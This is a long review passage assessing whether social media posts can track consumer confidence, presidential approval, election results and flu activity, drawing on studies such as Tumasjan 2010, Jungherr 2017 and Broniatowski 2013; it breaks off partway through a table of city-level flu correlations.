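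An analyst who can choose the settings has many chances to find a match by luck. With ten independent attempts on unrelated data, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Conrad and colleagues varied the smoothing from 1 to 100 days and the lag by up to 100 days in either direction, which gives 20,100 combinations. Neighbouring combinations give similar answers, so these amount to far fewer than 20,100 independent attempts, but an analyst also has to choose a search word, a word list and a formula, which adds more attempts.

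The correlations in that grid were generally highest with the heaviest smoothing and with tweets about 100 days ahead of the survey, at the edge of the range. Twitter users might form opinions a few days before everyone else, but the researchers could think of no reason they would be more than three months ahead.

One way to reduce the problem is to look at changes instead of levels. Conrad and colleagues used comovement, the share of periods in which two series move in the same direction:

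comovement = changes in the same direction / all changes

Unrelated series usually score about 0.5. The invented series above score 0 out of 7, despite their correlation of 0.69. But trends can inflate comovement too, since two unrelated series that both rise every month score 1.

Comovement between "jobs" tweets and the Michigan index in 2008 and 2009 was 0.47 from day to day and 0.52 from week to week. The daily figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Michigan interviews about 500 people a month, or roughly 17 a day, so daily changes in the index mostly reflect which people happened to answer. Even an excellent measure of public opinion would have trouble matching those changes.

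Monthly changes are less noisy, but two years contain only 23 of them, so moving the start of each month by one day can mean a borderline significant result is no longer significant. Comovement was 0.70 (16 out of 23) when months started on the 1st and 0.61 (14 out of 23) when they started on the 2nd. If each monthly change were a coin toss, 16 or more matches would occur about 5% of the time and 14 or more about 20% of the time.

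### Does the tone of tweets track presidential approval?

Cody, Reagan and colleagues (2016), in *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter*, claimed that tweets could predict Obama's approval three months ahead. They used people's ratings of how happy individual words are, from 1 to 9. For tweets containing "Obama", they averaged the ratings of the other words, leaving out neutral words rated between 4 and 6. This average correlated strongly with Gallup's approval rating for the same quarter, and more strongly with the next quarter's.

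But Cody and colleagues found this match afterwards rather than forecasting it. They compared the lags using the complete data, which covered fewer than 30 quarters. Approval was highest at the start of Obama's presidency and lowest in mid-2014, and the tone of the tweets also declined over those years. Cody and colleagues didn't check whether the tweets predicted next quarter's approval better than assuming it would equal this quarter's.

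Pasek, McClain and colleagues (2020), in *Who's Tweeting About the President?*, tested the relationship much more thoroughly. They compared 120 million tweets containing "Obama" with Gallup's approval data from January 2009 to September 2014. The correlation was 0.67 after smoothing, but only 0.18 when they removed the long decline by measuring each series against its own 132-day moving average. It also averaged 0.18 across all the one-year periods in the data and was negative in 28% of them. The tweets therefore contained very little information about how approval changed within a year, which is what someone replacing a poll would want to know.

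Without smoothing, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.44. Noise in the poll explains part of that drop, because on an average day only about 146 people gave a usable answer to the approval question, for a margin of error of about ±8 points. That noise can't explain the low figure for departures from the moving average, because Pasek and colleagues calculated it from smoothed data.

Some of the largest changes in tone had little to do with Obama's performance as president. Tweets became much more negative on 23 April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions had injured Obama. They became more positive on his birthday. People who disapprove of a president can still be horrified by an attack on him or wish him a happy birthday.

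Pasek and colleagues also looked for groups of Americans whose approval matched the tweets better. From 828 combinations of characteristics such as education, income and race, a statistical model selected a mix that raised the correlation to 0.90, or to 0.63 with the long-term trend removed. The mix gave the most weight to Republicans without a high school diploma and to people with postgraduate education who earned $36,000 to $48,000. It's hard to see why these two groups should determine the tone of tweets about Obama. A good fit isn't surprising with 828 combinations to choose from, and the researchers had no new data to test the model on.

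### When should posts and economic surveys agree?

A correlation is more convincing if researchers say beforehand where they expect to find it. In *The Stability of Economic Correlations over Time*, Pasek, Yan and colleagues (2018) predicted that tweets about "jobs" would match people's views on whether the national economy had recently got better or worse more closely than their views on its current state or their own finances, and the results agreed. The match didn't depend on how closely Twitter users resembled the population, so an unrepresentative user base was probably not the main problem.

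But the correlations varied greatly over time and seemed to appear when the economy was volatile, perhaps because people have more reason to talk about the economy when it is changing quickly. The yearly results from Conrad and colleagues don't fit this pattern well. Consumer confidence fell through 2008, during a financial crisis, yet the correlation that year was only 0.21.

Conrad and colleagues also compared tweets about news and politics with the survey question about national business conditions, which should be a favourable case. The correlation was −0.41 in 2013 and 0.80 in the first half of 2014. Someone using these tweets to track opinion would need to know in advance whether the correlation would be positive or negative.

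Cody and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern with the word "job". The tone of posts containing it matched the Michigan index better from 2011 onwards, whereas the earlier research had found that "jobs" stopped matching after 2011. They used a different word and scoring method, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But if both words measured consumer confidence, they should match the index in roughly the same years.

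Posts should also be compared with other cheap, fast sources, such as share prices. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, with US consumer confidence around major events. The correlation was 0.88 for monthly levels and 0.79 for month-to-month changes. The first figure overstates the match because the researchers rescaled the share index to fit the range of the confidence index around each event. The second is stronger evidence, but both come from selected periods of unusually intense economic news. Share prices also matched confidence less well during the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank than during the COVID-19 crash.

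### Forecasts of consumer confidence

The best evidence in favour of posts comes from researchers who combined them with other data and tested the forecasts on months they hadn't used to fit the model. In *Does High Frequency Social Media Data Improve Forecasts*, Lehrer, Xie and Zeng (2021) used an hourly measure of the tone of tweets to forecast the monthly Consumer Confidence Index. They used mixed data sampling, which estimates how much weight to give recent and older hours instead of weighting them equally. They reported that adding the tweets greatly improved the forecasts, whichever forecasting method they used.

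The *Online Appendix* (2019) reports more mixed results for forecasts two months ahead. Adding tweets through the new technique reduced the mean squared error for six of ten forecasting methods and increased it for the other four, compared with what appears to be a baseline without tweets. The best method without tweets had a root mean squared error of 3.9 index points, and the best with tweets had 3.6.

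That improvement is real but small, and it depends on picking the right method. The method that did best with tweets ranked only eighth of ten without them. But it also did best with tweets when forecasting one month ahead, so a forecaster might reasonably have chosen it. This is much better evidence than a correlation between two trending series, but it supports only using tweets to improve a forecast, because the forecasters still needed past survey results to fit their models.

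In *Social media data reveals signal for public consumer perceptions*, Pokhriyal, Dara and colleagues (2020) responded directly to the disappearing "jobs" correlation. They analysed the content and tone of Reddit posts from 2008 to 2019. For each new value of the confidence index, they refitted a flexible statistical model, which also measures its own uncertainty, to a recent stretch of posts and survey results. They reported that the model could estimate confidence several months ahead and was far more accurate than forecasts based on the index's own past values.

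Refitting the model lets it adapt when people start writing about the economy differently, which a fixed word list can't do. But the researchers tried many lags and smoothing windows and found that these had an important effect on the results, so the model needs to be tested with settings fixed in advance. They proposed using the model to run surveys less often, and recalibrating it with the surveys that remain. This could save a lot of money without replacing surveys altogether.

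### Opinions on political issues

Polls on specific issues are often infrequent, which makes posts an attractive substitute but also hard to test. Cody and colleagues compared the tone of tweets with annual Gallup questions from 2009 to 2015. Tweets about Iraq and religion tracked opinion well, while tweets about Afghanistan and immigration did not. Each correlation used only about seven data points, and with so few, a correlation has to be above 0.75 to pass the usual significance test.

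Comparing places avoids the problem of shared trends over time. For *After Sandy Hook Elementary* (2016), Benton, Hancock and colleagues collected over 70 million tweets about guns in the year after the December 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut. They used hashtags such as #momsdemandaction and #gunrights to identify supporters and opponents of gun control. Only 0.6% of the tweets had such a hashtag, and the researchers could assign 38% of those to a US state. Each state's share of pro-control tweets had a correlation of 0.51 with support for universal background checks in 20 polls from 16 states.

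This result is more credible than many of the correlations over time because there was no lag or smoothing window to adjust, but it is imprecise. Treating the 20 polls as independent gives a 95% range from about 0.09 to 0.78, and they weren't fully independent, because four states appeared twice with the same Twitter figure. The polls also asked specifically about background checks, while the hashtags concerned gun control in general. A state's politics could explain the match, since more liberal states probably have both more support for background checks and more people tweeting for gun control. If so, the state's last election result might predict the polls just as well.

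A correlation between states also doesn't show whether tweets can track changes in opinion over time. Benton and colleagues counted far more tweets for gun control than against it over the full year, but gun-rights tweets overtook them in April 2013, when the Senate rejected a bill to expand background checks. Opponents of the bill had a victory to celebrate that week, so they could easily have tweeted more without anyone changing their mind about guns.

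## Can posts predict elections?

An election is a better test of predictions from posts than a poll is, because its date is fixed in advance, its official result has no sampling error, and there is no daily series for the analyst to smooth or shift. *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010) reported that German parties' shares of tweets closely matched their shares of the vote in 2009. The match depended on leaving out one party, and the same kind of count did badly at the next German election. Other results are more favourable, but several are predictions of polls rather than votes, and others barely improve on predictions based on who already holds the seat.

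### The German election of 2009

Tumasjan and colleagues collected 104,003 tweets posted between 13 August and 19 September 2009, stopping eight days before the election. Each tweet named one of the six parties in parliament or one of their leading politicians. They predicted that each party's share of the vote would equal its share of the mentions. The predictions put all six parties in the right order, with a mean absolute error of 1.65 percentage points, slightly larger than the errors of the final polls.

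The researchers were surprised that this worked, because 4% of the users had written over 40% of the messages. They suggested that the large number of users might have made the tweets as a whole more representative.

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the count with tweets they had collected themselves. For the same parties and dates, their error was even smaller, at 1.51 points. Then they added the Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet policy and had many supporters online:

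| Party | Mentions, six parties (%) | Votes, six parties (%) | Mentions with Pirates (%) | Votes with Pirates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 30.1 | 29.0 | 18.6 | 28.4 |
| SPD | 26.6 | 24.5 | 14.7 | 24.0 |
| FDP | 17.3 | 15.5 | 11.2 | 15.2 |
| The Left | 12.4 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| Greens | 8.0 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| CSU | 5.6 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Pirates | – | – | 34.8 | 2.1 |

The six-party mentions are from Tumasjan and colleagues' data, and the mentions that include the Pirate Party are from the replication. Adding the Pirates raised the mean absolute error to more than 9 points, which is worse than the 7.1 points from predicting the same share for all seven parties.

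Tumasjan and colleagues had not explained why they chose those six parties. Even if their reason was that everyone knew the Pirates had no chance of entering parliament, people probably knew that from polls, as Jungherr and colleagues pointed out. A method that needs polls to decide which parties to count can't replace polls.

The dates were also arbitrary. With the Pirates left out again, continuing the count to election day raised the replication's error from 1.51 to 2.13 points, and using only 17 to 19 September raised it to 3.34. This is a less serious problem than the choice of parties, because even 3.34 is lower than the 3.75 points that Gayo-Avello calculated for predicting a repeat of the previous election's result.

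In *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2012), Tumasjan and colleagues defended the conclusions of their 2010 paper. According to Gayo-Avello's *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012), they also said that tweets should complement polls, not replace them, and that prediction had not been their main finding. Gayo-Avello thought they were toning down their claims, and pointed out that the 2010 paper's title contained the words "predicting elections". The criticism is a little unfair, because that paper had already suggested using tweets alongside polls. But Tumasjan and colleagues did not test there whether combining the two predicted the result better than polls alone.

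### Would a simpler method have done better?

Gayo-Avello's survey lists eight flaws in research on predicting elections from Twitter. Researchers had no agreed way of counting a "vote", so some counted tweets, some users and some only positive tweets. They also disagreed about whether predictions should match polls, the popular vote or seats in parliament. They generally ignored the many people who never tweet about politics, and they often compared their results with chance, which is too easy a test.

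Chance is too easy because sitting politicians usually win. Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello, in *How (Not) To Predict Elections*, proposed that a method should have to beat the rule "the incumbent wins", which they said was right about nine times in ten. (The rule can't be used when the incumbent isn't running.) They tried two methods on six US races from 2010, counting tweets that named each candidate and scoring tweets with a word list. Gayo-Avello gives the results:

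| State | Error, tweet counts (points) | Right winner? | Error, sentiment (points) | Right winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 6.3 | No | 1.2 | Yes |
| Colorado | 24.6 | No | 12.4 | Yes |
| Nevada | 2.1 | Yes | 4.7 | No |
| California | 3.8 | Yes | 6.3 | No |
| Kentucky | 39.6 | Yes | 1.2 | Yes |
| Delaware | 26.5 | No | 19.8 | No |

Each method correctly predicted three winners out of six, as many as one would expect from tossing a coin. Tweet counts predicted the right winner in Kentucky despite missing the vote shares by almost 40 points. The sentiment score missed by only 6.3 points in California but predicted the wrong winner.

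For vote shares, Gayo-Avello used the previous election's result as the baseline. These are the MAEs, in percentage points, for the elections that researchers had studied by then:

| Election | Repeating the last result | Tweet counts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (selected states) | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
| Germany, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | – |
| US, 2010 (the six races above) | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
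| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | – |
| Dutch senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 2.00 |

Tweet counts beat the baseline in three elections and lost to it in three. They won by about 2 points at most, but lost the two American comparisons by 8 and 10 points. In Germany, they beat the baseline only if the Pirate Party is left out. Sentiment beat the baseline in three elections out of four, but the Irish researchers had trained their method on polls for the same election, and the Dutch researchers had used polls to correct for users' political leanings. Only the 2010 US result is independent of polls, and there the sentiment score predicted the wrong winner half the time.

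The table includes only results that researchers chose to publish. Gayo-Avello warns that failed predictions often go unpublished, so the full record is probably worse.

Gayo-Avello's data from 2008 show why averaging over many tweets didn't remove the errors. On election day, the website TwitVote asked people to tweet how they had voted, which let him compare these declared votes with the same users' earlier tweets. A word-list method was right 88.8% of the time when it classified someone as an Obama voter, but only 17.7% of the time when it classified someone as a McCain voter. Tweet counts were even less accurate, doing worse than random guessing for both candidates. The methods he tested predicted that Obama would win every state in the analysis, including Texas.

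### The German election of 2013

In *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion* (2017), Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues ran a much more thorough test on the next German election. They bought from a data vendor all public tweets that matched their search terms from 1 July to election day, 22 September 2013. They kept only tweets by people who used Twitter in German, which left 1.39 million messages by 98,149 users. The test covered eight parties: the six in parliament, the Pirates, and Alternative for Germany (AfD), a new party critical of the euro.

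They then compared several ways of predicting the vote:

| Method | MAE (points) |
|---|---|
| Median of earlier polls | 1.07 |
| Repeating the 2009 result | 3.58 |
| Share of keyword mentions | 7.36 |
| Share of hashtag mentions | 9.68 |
| Share of positive tweets, labelled by hand | 13.08 |
| Share of positive tweets, Hopkins–King method | 14.79 |
| Share of positive hashtags | 16.77 |
| Share of users naming the party in a hashtag | 19.06 |
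| Share of users naming the party by keyword | 21.11 |

Every Twitter measure had at least twice the error of a prediction that repeated the 2009 result. Predicting 12.5% for each of the eight parties would have given an error of 9.2 points, which is lower than the error in every row below keyword mentions in the table. The polls were at a slight disadvantage because their median included only polls up to 1 September, three weeks before the vote.

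The user counts did worst partly because many users named several parties, so the parties' shares added up to far more than 100%. One could rescale the shares, but the researchers found no convincing method for doing so in earlier work.

The largest error in the hashtag count was again for the Pirates, who won 2.2% of the vote but had 29% of the mentions. The CDU won 34.1% of the vote but had only 14% of the mentions.

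But leaving out small parties would not have made the method accurate this time. The published counts for only the six parties in parliament, the same ones that Tumasjan and colleagues chose in 2009, give an error of 7.7 points for keywords and 7.3 for hashtags, compared with 1.65 points at the previous election. The CDU still gets far too few mentions and the FDP far too many.

Choosing different dates wouldn't have helped either. Jungherr and colleagues calculated the error separately for each day, and it varied but was never low enough to compete with polls. Counting mentions of politicians instead of parties would have been worse. Chancellor Angela Merkel received so many mentions that the count would have overestimated the CDU's vote share by about 40 percentage points.

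The researchers also checked whether mentions rose and fell with the polls. For keywords, the correlations between parties' daily mention shares and their poll results ranged from −0.11 to 0.20. Shifting the series by a day produced a few larger correlations, but the largest, −0.56, had the wrong sign. It was for hashtags naming the Greens, whose poll ratings fell during the campaign while their mentions rose. Support for most parties changed very little that summer, so even a good measure might have correlated weakly with the polls. But a good measure would also have been steadier than the Twitter shares. The standard deviation of the CDU/CSU's poll rating was about 1 point, compared with 2.8 points for its share of keyword mentions.

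### Attention or support?

Jungherr and colleagues argue that counts of party mentions measure attention to parties, and that researchers have mistaken this attention for support. People name a party because it is in the news, someone else has mentioned it or its leader has just been on television. They may like the party, dislike it or have no opinion.

Mentions of a party can rise because it is doing badly, as they did for the FDP, a liberal party. On 15 September, a week before the federal election, it unexpectedly failed to win any seats in Bavaria's state parliament. Mentions of the party then shot up, and people spent the following week speculating about whether the same thing would happen nationally. The FDP received 16.6% of the keyword mentions but only 4.8% of the vote, and it lost all its seats in the federal parliament.

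Psychologists and survey researchers have long guarded against this kind of mistake by checking a new measure for convergent validity, meaning that it agrees with established measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity, meaning that it can be told apart from measures of other things. Suppose a party's mentions have a correlation of 0.5 with its poll rating but 0.9 with the number of news stories about the party. The mentions are then probably measuring news coverage, and the match with the polls may disappear when the party is next in the news for a scandal.

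According to Jungherr and colleagues, almost everyone who claimed that tweets measure support had tested only for convergent validity, which is agreement with another measure of the same thing. Mentions could match an election result because they measure support, or because they measure attention and the most popular parties were also the most talked about. This test can't distinguish between the two.

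The researchers' evidence for the attention explanation is suggestive but incomplete. Mentions of the two largest parties jumped on 1 September, when their leaders debated on television, and mentions of all the parties rose as the election approached. But the researchers did not compare mentions with a separate measure of attention, such as the amount of news coverage. They say mentions are an imperfect measure even of attention.

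The most likely reason for the errors is that the people praising parties on Twitter were very different from the voters. Germans on Twitter often added a plus or minus sign to a party's hashtag to show approval or disapproval. The AfD and the Pirates together received 78% of the approving hashtags but won only 6.9% of the vote. The difference between attention and support can't fully explain the errors, because counting only positive tweets, which are much better evidence of support than mentions, made the predictions worse. Bad software can't explain them either, because the error was 13.08 points even when people labelled the tweets by hand.

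The AfD received 24,845 approving hashtags and 24,929 disapproving ones, so a plain count of mentions combined nearly equal numbers of opposite opinions. Just 1,010 users wrote all the approving ones, about 25 each, while CDU supporters wrote about four each. Counting each approving user once per party would reduce the AfD's share from 40% to 15%, but the Pirates would still have 45%. Measuring support correctly therefore isn't enough if one party's supporters are much more likely to post.

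Jungherr and colleagues do not claim that mentions can never match votes. They studied one election in a country where relatively few people used Twitter and two parties with few voters were unusually prominent online. Mentions may match votes where the parties that dominate online also dominate at the ballot box. But a forecaster would need to know beforehand whether this is true, most likely from polls or past results.

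### Stronger evidence for posts

The United States is a more favourable setting, because two parties win nearly all the votes and no equivalent of the Pirates can dominate the count. DiGrazia and colleagues (2013) analysed two past cycles of elections to the US House of Representatives, rather than forecasting new ones. Candidates who received more of the tweets tended to do better, even after the researchers allowed for incumbency, how each district usually votes, news coverage and local demographics.

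Journalists objected that most House races are easy to predict anyway. According to Roll Call's *Twitter Can't Yet Predict Elections* (2013), more than 90% of House members seeking re-election had won in 19 of the previous 23 elections. One of the researchers, Fabio Rojas, had described 406 races in 2010 as competitive, but analysts at the Rothenberg Political Report rated only a little over 100 seats as anything other than safe.

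The researchers' statistical controls partly answer this objection, because they suggest that tweets contain some information that incumbency does not. But they don't show how many more winners a forecaster would pick by using tweets. In other studies that measured this, the gain was small:

- For the 2010 US elections, a model using party, incumbency and similar facts picked 81.5% of the winners. Adding candidates' own tweets raised this to 83.8%, according to Gayo-Avello.
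- In New Zealand in 2011, a similar set of basic facts picked 88.1% of the winners, and adding the candidates' numbers of Facebook friends raised this to 90.5%. Facebook friends alone picked only 16.7%, as Phillips and colleagues report.

Andrea Ceron and colleagues analyzed tweets more carefully, using the Hopkins–King method. Phillips and colleagues report that the method was roughly as accurate as polls for the 2012 French presidential election. For that year's French legislative elections, its mean absolute error was 2.38 points, compared with an average of 1.23 for polls. Phillips and colleagues call these results forecasts, but they don't state whether Ceron's team published them before the vote or whether they beat a repeat of the previous result. An error of 2.38 points is respectable for a method without a random sample. But when Jungherr and colleagues used Hopkins–King in Germany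 a year later, the error was 14.79 points, so the method's results in one country don't guarantee accuracy elsewhere.

Phillips and colleagues also describe a study of the 2012 Republican primaries in which accuracy varied widely by platform. The mean absolute error was 1.64 points for Facebook and 1.67 for blogs, but 5.33 for Twitter and 10.42 for YouTube. The study had very few results to test against, so it's unclear whether Facebook would do better again. From all the studies they reviewed, they concluded that researchers can forecast elections from social media, but less accurately than with polls.

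Nicholas Beauchamp tried to use tweets to predict state polls during the 2012 US presidential campaign, which would be useful because many states have few polls. He fitted a model to existing polls to find which words in tweets went with support for each candidate, then used those words to estimate further polls. *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (Bovet, Morone and Makse, 2016) reports that the tweets improved the state-level predictions. One of the methods he compared this with was extending the recent trend in the polls in a straight line. However, he was predicting polls rather than the election result, and the model could not be trained without existing polls.

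Bovet and colleagues had a similar target for the 2016 election, the New York Times's national polling average. They collected 171 million tweets that named Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, from 11 million users. Hashtags such as #ImWithHer and #NeverHillary provided about a million examples of support or opposition, which they used to train a program to classify the other tweets. Each day, they assigned each user to the candidate most of that user's tweets favoured. Clinton's share of users, smoothed over 13 days, had a correlation of 0.93 with her share in the polling average and changed about ten days earlier.

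The model was fitted entirely to data from before September, then used to predict the polling average seven days ahead until election day. This was done after the election, so it was a simulated forecast. The RMSE was 0.40 points, compared with 1.19 for extending the polls' recent trend in a straight line and 0.83 for always predicting the average from the earlier period.

This is probably the most impressive result of its kind, but the baselines were rather weak. The obvious baseline is to predict that next week's polling average will be the same as today's, and the researchers did not report how accurate that would have been. The polling average was also very stable. Predicting the same number for more than two months gave an error of only 0.83 points, so there wasn't much movement for tweets to explain.

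The polls also supplied the level of the estimates. The fitted formula was approximately

Clinton's poll share = 41.5 + 0.185 × her share of Twitter users

where both shares are percentages and exclude everyone but the two candidates' supporters. A rise from 50% to 60% on Twitter therefore adds less than 2 points to the estimate, from about 50.8% to 52.6%. The researchers say themselves that Twitter can't provide the exact percentages and that they did not try to predict the election.

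Whether Trump or Clinton was ahead on Twitter depended on whether one counted tweets or users. Among tweets with hashtags favouring only one side, Trump led by 9.6 million to 3.0 million. Counting users each day gave Clinton an average lead of 55% to 40%. Counting each user once for the whole campaign gave her 64% to 28%. The results differ because Trump's supporters tweeted more often, an average of 3.9 times a day compared with 2.6 for Clinton's. The daily count of users put the candidates in the same order as the polls, but it's hard to see how anyone could have known to use it without the polls.

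Bovet and colleagues' measure records which candidate each user supports, which they present as an advance over measuring attention. Attention still drove much of the measure's daily movement, however. Clinton's share rose mainly when more of her supporters tweeted, especially during the party conventions and televised debates, while the number of Trump supporters tweeting changed much less. Her share could therefore rise without anyone switching sides. Polls can shift in the same way if excited supporters are more willing to answer, which might explain why the Twitter measure and the polls moved together so closely.

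### Polls that Twitter users run themselves

Twitter also lets users post a question with a few possible answers for others to vote on. These polls are a useful comparison because nobody has to guess from a tweet's wording whom its author supports, though they aren't survey surrogates, since someone does ask a question. If the polls still give the wrong answer, the main problem must be something other than misread tweets, most obviously who takes part.

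In *Analyzing Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls*, Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024) found 1,753 Twitter polls about the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, with just over a million votes in total. Some asked whom people would vote for and others asked who would win. In 2020, Trump got 60% of the votes for the two main candidates in the median Twitter poll and 43% in the median ordinary poll. The gap was about 20 points in 2016. Ordinary polls underestimated Trump in both elections, but by much less than Twitter polls overestimated him.

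Twitter polls with more votes were less accurate. Among the most popular 15% of polls, Trump's median share was 69% in 2016 and 86% in 2020. Popular polls spread through retweets, so a poll that starts among one candidate's supporters can keep reaching more people who agree with them, in which case the extra votes don't make the sample more representative.

Twitter doesn't reveal who voted in a poll, so Scarano and colleagues studied the people who retweeted or liked the polls. These people were further to the right than voters in exit polls, although American social media users in general lean towards the Democrats. An automated classifier labelled 17% of the retweeters as likely bots, compared with 4% of the poll creators. Trump was also listed first more often than his opponent. In polls with three or four answers, the options nearer the top tended to get more votes. But order made little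 or no difference in the two-answer polls, which were 72% of the total, so it can't explain most of the bias.

An earlier version of the study, *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (2024), reported that statistical weighting could reduce the errors to as little as 1% to 2%. The published version no longer includes this as a research question. Scarano and colleagues still suggest that Twitter polls could help correct ordinary polls, since the two are wrong in opposite directions. That would require the size of the Twitter error to be predictable, but in the most popular polls, Trump's share rose by 17 points between 2016 and 2020, while his share of the actual vote hardly changed.

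## Can posts track disease?

Illness is in some ways easier to track than opinion or votes, because people who are ill often say so. Posts about symptoms have closely matched US flu seasons, and adding tweets to official data has improved estimates of current flu activity. But the match varies a lot between cities, and news about a disease can cause a surge in posts that looks like an outbreak.

### What the clinics report

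Most of the US studies use the same benchmark, the percentage of patient visits that were for influenza-like illness in the Outpatient Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network (ILINet). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the network, and clinics in it report each week how many patients they saw and how many had such an illness. Influenza-like illness means a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) and a cough or sore throat. In the 2012–13 and 2013–14 seasons, which many of the studies cover, the definition also excluded illnesses with a known cause other than flu.

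CDC publishes this figure about a week after the end of the week it covers, when some of the visits are already two weeks old. It also revises the figure as late reports arrive. For the last full week of November 2025, CDC first reported 3.0%. It raised this to 3.1% after clinics reported about 33,000 more visits, according to its *PERCENTAGE OF VISITS FOR INFLUENZA-LIKE-ILLNESS REPORTED BY ILINet 2025-2026 Season*. *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting* (Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski, 2014) found that first figures differed from final ones by an average of 0.14 percentage points.

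The benchmark is itself only a proxy for flu infections. It leaves out people with flu who stay at home, and it includes people with other viruses that cause a fever and a cough. CDC also publishes the percentage of laboratory tests that detect influenza, which had a correlation of 0.92 with the clinic figure from 2013 to 2015, according to *Combining Search, Social Media, and Traditional Data Sources to Improve Influenza Surveillance* (Santillana, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015). So a measure that has a correlation of 0.98 with the clinic figure doesn't necessarily track infections that well.

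Many of the patients counted in the benchmark are also too young to post. At the start of October 2025, children under five accounted for about 5% of all visits but about 20% of visits for influenza-like illness, based on the age groups in CDC's *U.S. Outpatient Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network (ILINet)*. Posts can match the benchmark only if parents write about their children's illnesses, or if flu rises and falls at about the same time in children and adults.

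### Separating infection from worry

A post saying "I have the flu" is evidence of a case, while "I'm worried about the flu" is mostly evidence that flu is in the news. In *The Use of Twitter to Track Levels of Disease Activity*, Signorini, Segre and Polgreen (2011) used tweets from the 2009 swine flu pandemic to study both public concern and the disease itself. Estimating infections requires separating the two. Keyword searches alone can't do this, and they also return posts unrelated to illness, such as tweets about "Bieber fever". In *Discovering Health Topics in Social Media Using Topic Models*, Paul and Dredze (2014) had people label 5,128 tweets containing health-related phrases, and only 36% were about the user's own health.

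One solution is to search for symptoms instead of the name of the disease. Gesualdo, Stilo and colleagues (2013), in *Influenza-Like Illness Surveillance on Twitter through Automated Learning of Naïve Language*, adapted the European health agency's definition of influenza-like illness. A tweet counted if it met this condition:

(fever OR feverishness OR malaise OR headache OR muscle pain) AND (cough OR sore throat OR shortness of breath)

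The official definition also requires symptoms to start suddenly, but the researchers couldn't turn that into a search term. They wrote a program that found everyday equivalents for the medical words by searching web pages for phrases such as "a common term for". On one day in February 2013, "pharyngitis" appeared in 26 tweets, while everyday expressions for it appeared about 235,000 times.

The researchers read 100 of the tweets that met the condition, and 97 were complaints of symptoms. The search misses anyone who writes only "I have the flu", and it can't distinguish flu from other infections with the same symptoms.

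Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013), in *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, instead trained software to recognise reports of infection. Their system passed each tweet through three classifiers, which tested in turn whether it was about health, was about flu, and reported an infection. "I hope I don't get the flu" should pass the flu test but fail the infection test. To allow for Twitter's growth, the researchers then divided the number of infection tweets by the total number of tweets in a random sample.

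In tests, about a quarter of the tweets the infection classifier accepted didn't report an infection, and it missed 13% of the tweets that did. As with tone, these errors matter less for tracking ups and downs if the error rates stay roughly constant from week to week.

### What can one flu season show?

Gesualdo and colleagues compared weekly tweets with the CDC's flu figures for 23 weeks of the 2012–13 season. The correlation was 0.981 for tweets that met the symptom condition and 0.899 for tweets containing "flu" or "influenza". For Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from searches, it was 0.966.

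The symptom figure comes from only 5,508 tweets in a 1% sample of Twitter worldwide. Too few had a known US location, so the researchers assumed that most English-language tweets came from the United States. They also smoothed the symptom series, and apparently not the others, which would have given it an advantage. The researchers had a larger collection from the second half of the season. Among the tweets in it that they could place in the United States, the symptom search still did better, but by much less, with a correlation of 0.974 before smoothing, compared with 0.944 for the words "flu" or "influenza".

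A bigger problem is that 23 weeks cover a single epidemic, with one rise and one fall. Anything that peaks in midwinter will correlate with the flu. Gesualdo and colleagues included a control, the number of tweets about zombies, which had a correlation of only 0.29. But there is little reason to expect interest in zombies to peak in midwinter, so tweets about snow or cold hands would have been a harder test.

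The shape of the curves is more informative. The news covered flu heavily that winter, and both the "flu" tweets and Google Flu Trends overestimated the peak, while the symptom tweets did not. We would expect this if news coverage affects symptom tweets less, though this is only one peak.

Broniatowski and colleagues built their system before the same season started and ran it live, which makes their results much more convincing than a match found afterwards. The correlation with CDC's figures was 0.93 for infection tweets and 0.75 for tweets containing flu keywords. The keyword count jumped when CDC issued a press release about flu in December and again when it held a press conference about bird flu in April, while the infection count rose slightly or not at all.

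Flu activity changed more than usual in 13 weeks. The infection tweets moved in the right direction in 11 of them and the keyword tweets in 6. Guessing by coin toss would get 11 or more right about 1% of the time.

The researchers also tried to remove the shared seasonal curve by calculating how much each series changed from week to week, and then how much those changes changed. For example, if flu visits go from 2% to 3% to 5%, the changes are 1 and 2 points, and the change in the change is 1 point. On this much stricter test, the correlation was still 0.82 for infection tweets, so they were tracking more than the arrival of winter. The correlation for keywords was 0.78, which was not a statistically significant difference, so the classifier's clearest benefit was keeping news stories from distorting the level.

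In both series, people tweeted about being ill in the same weeks that they saw doctors. The tweets were useful only because researchers could count them before CDC published its figures.

### Why do results differ between cities?

National figures can hide large local differences. Nagel, Tsou and colleagues (2013), in *The Complex Relationship of Realspace Events and Messages in Cyberspace*, collected tweets containing "flu" from within 17 miles of the centres of 11 US cities in 2012–13. Aslam, Tsou and colleagues (2014), in *The Reliability of Tweets as a Supplementary Method of Seasonal Influenza Surveillance*, repeated the exercise the next winter and added a classifier to find people who were probably ill. Here are the correlations for seven of the cities:

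| City | All "flu" tweets, 2012–13 | All "flu" tweets, 2013–14 | Probably ill, 2013–14 | Probably ill, against emergency data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.57 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
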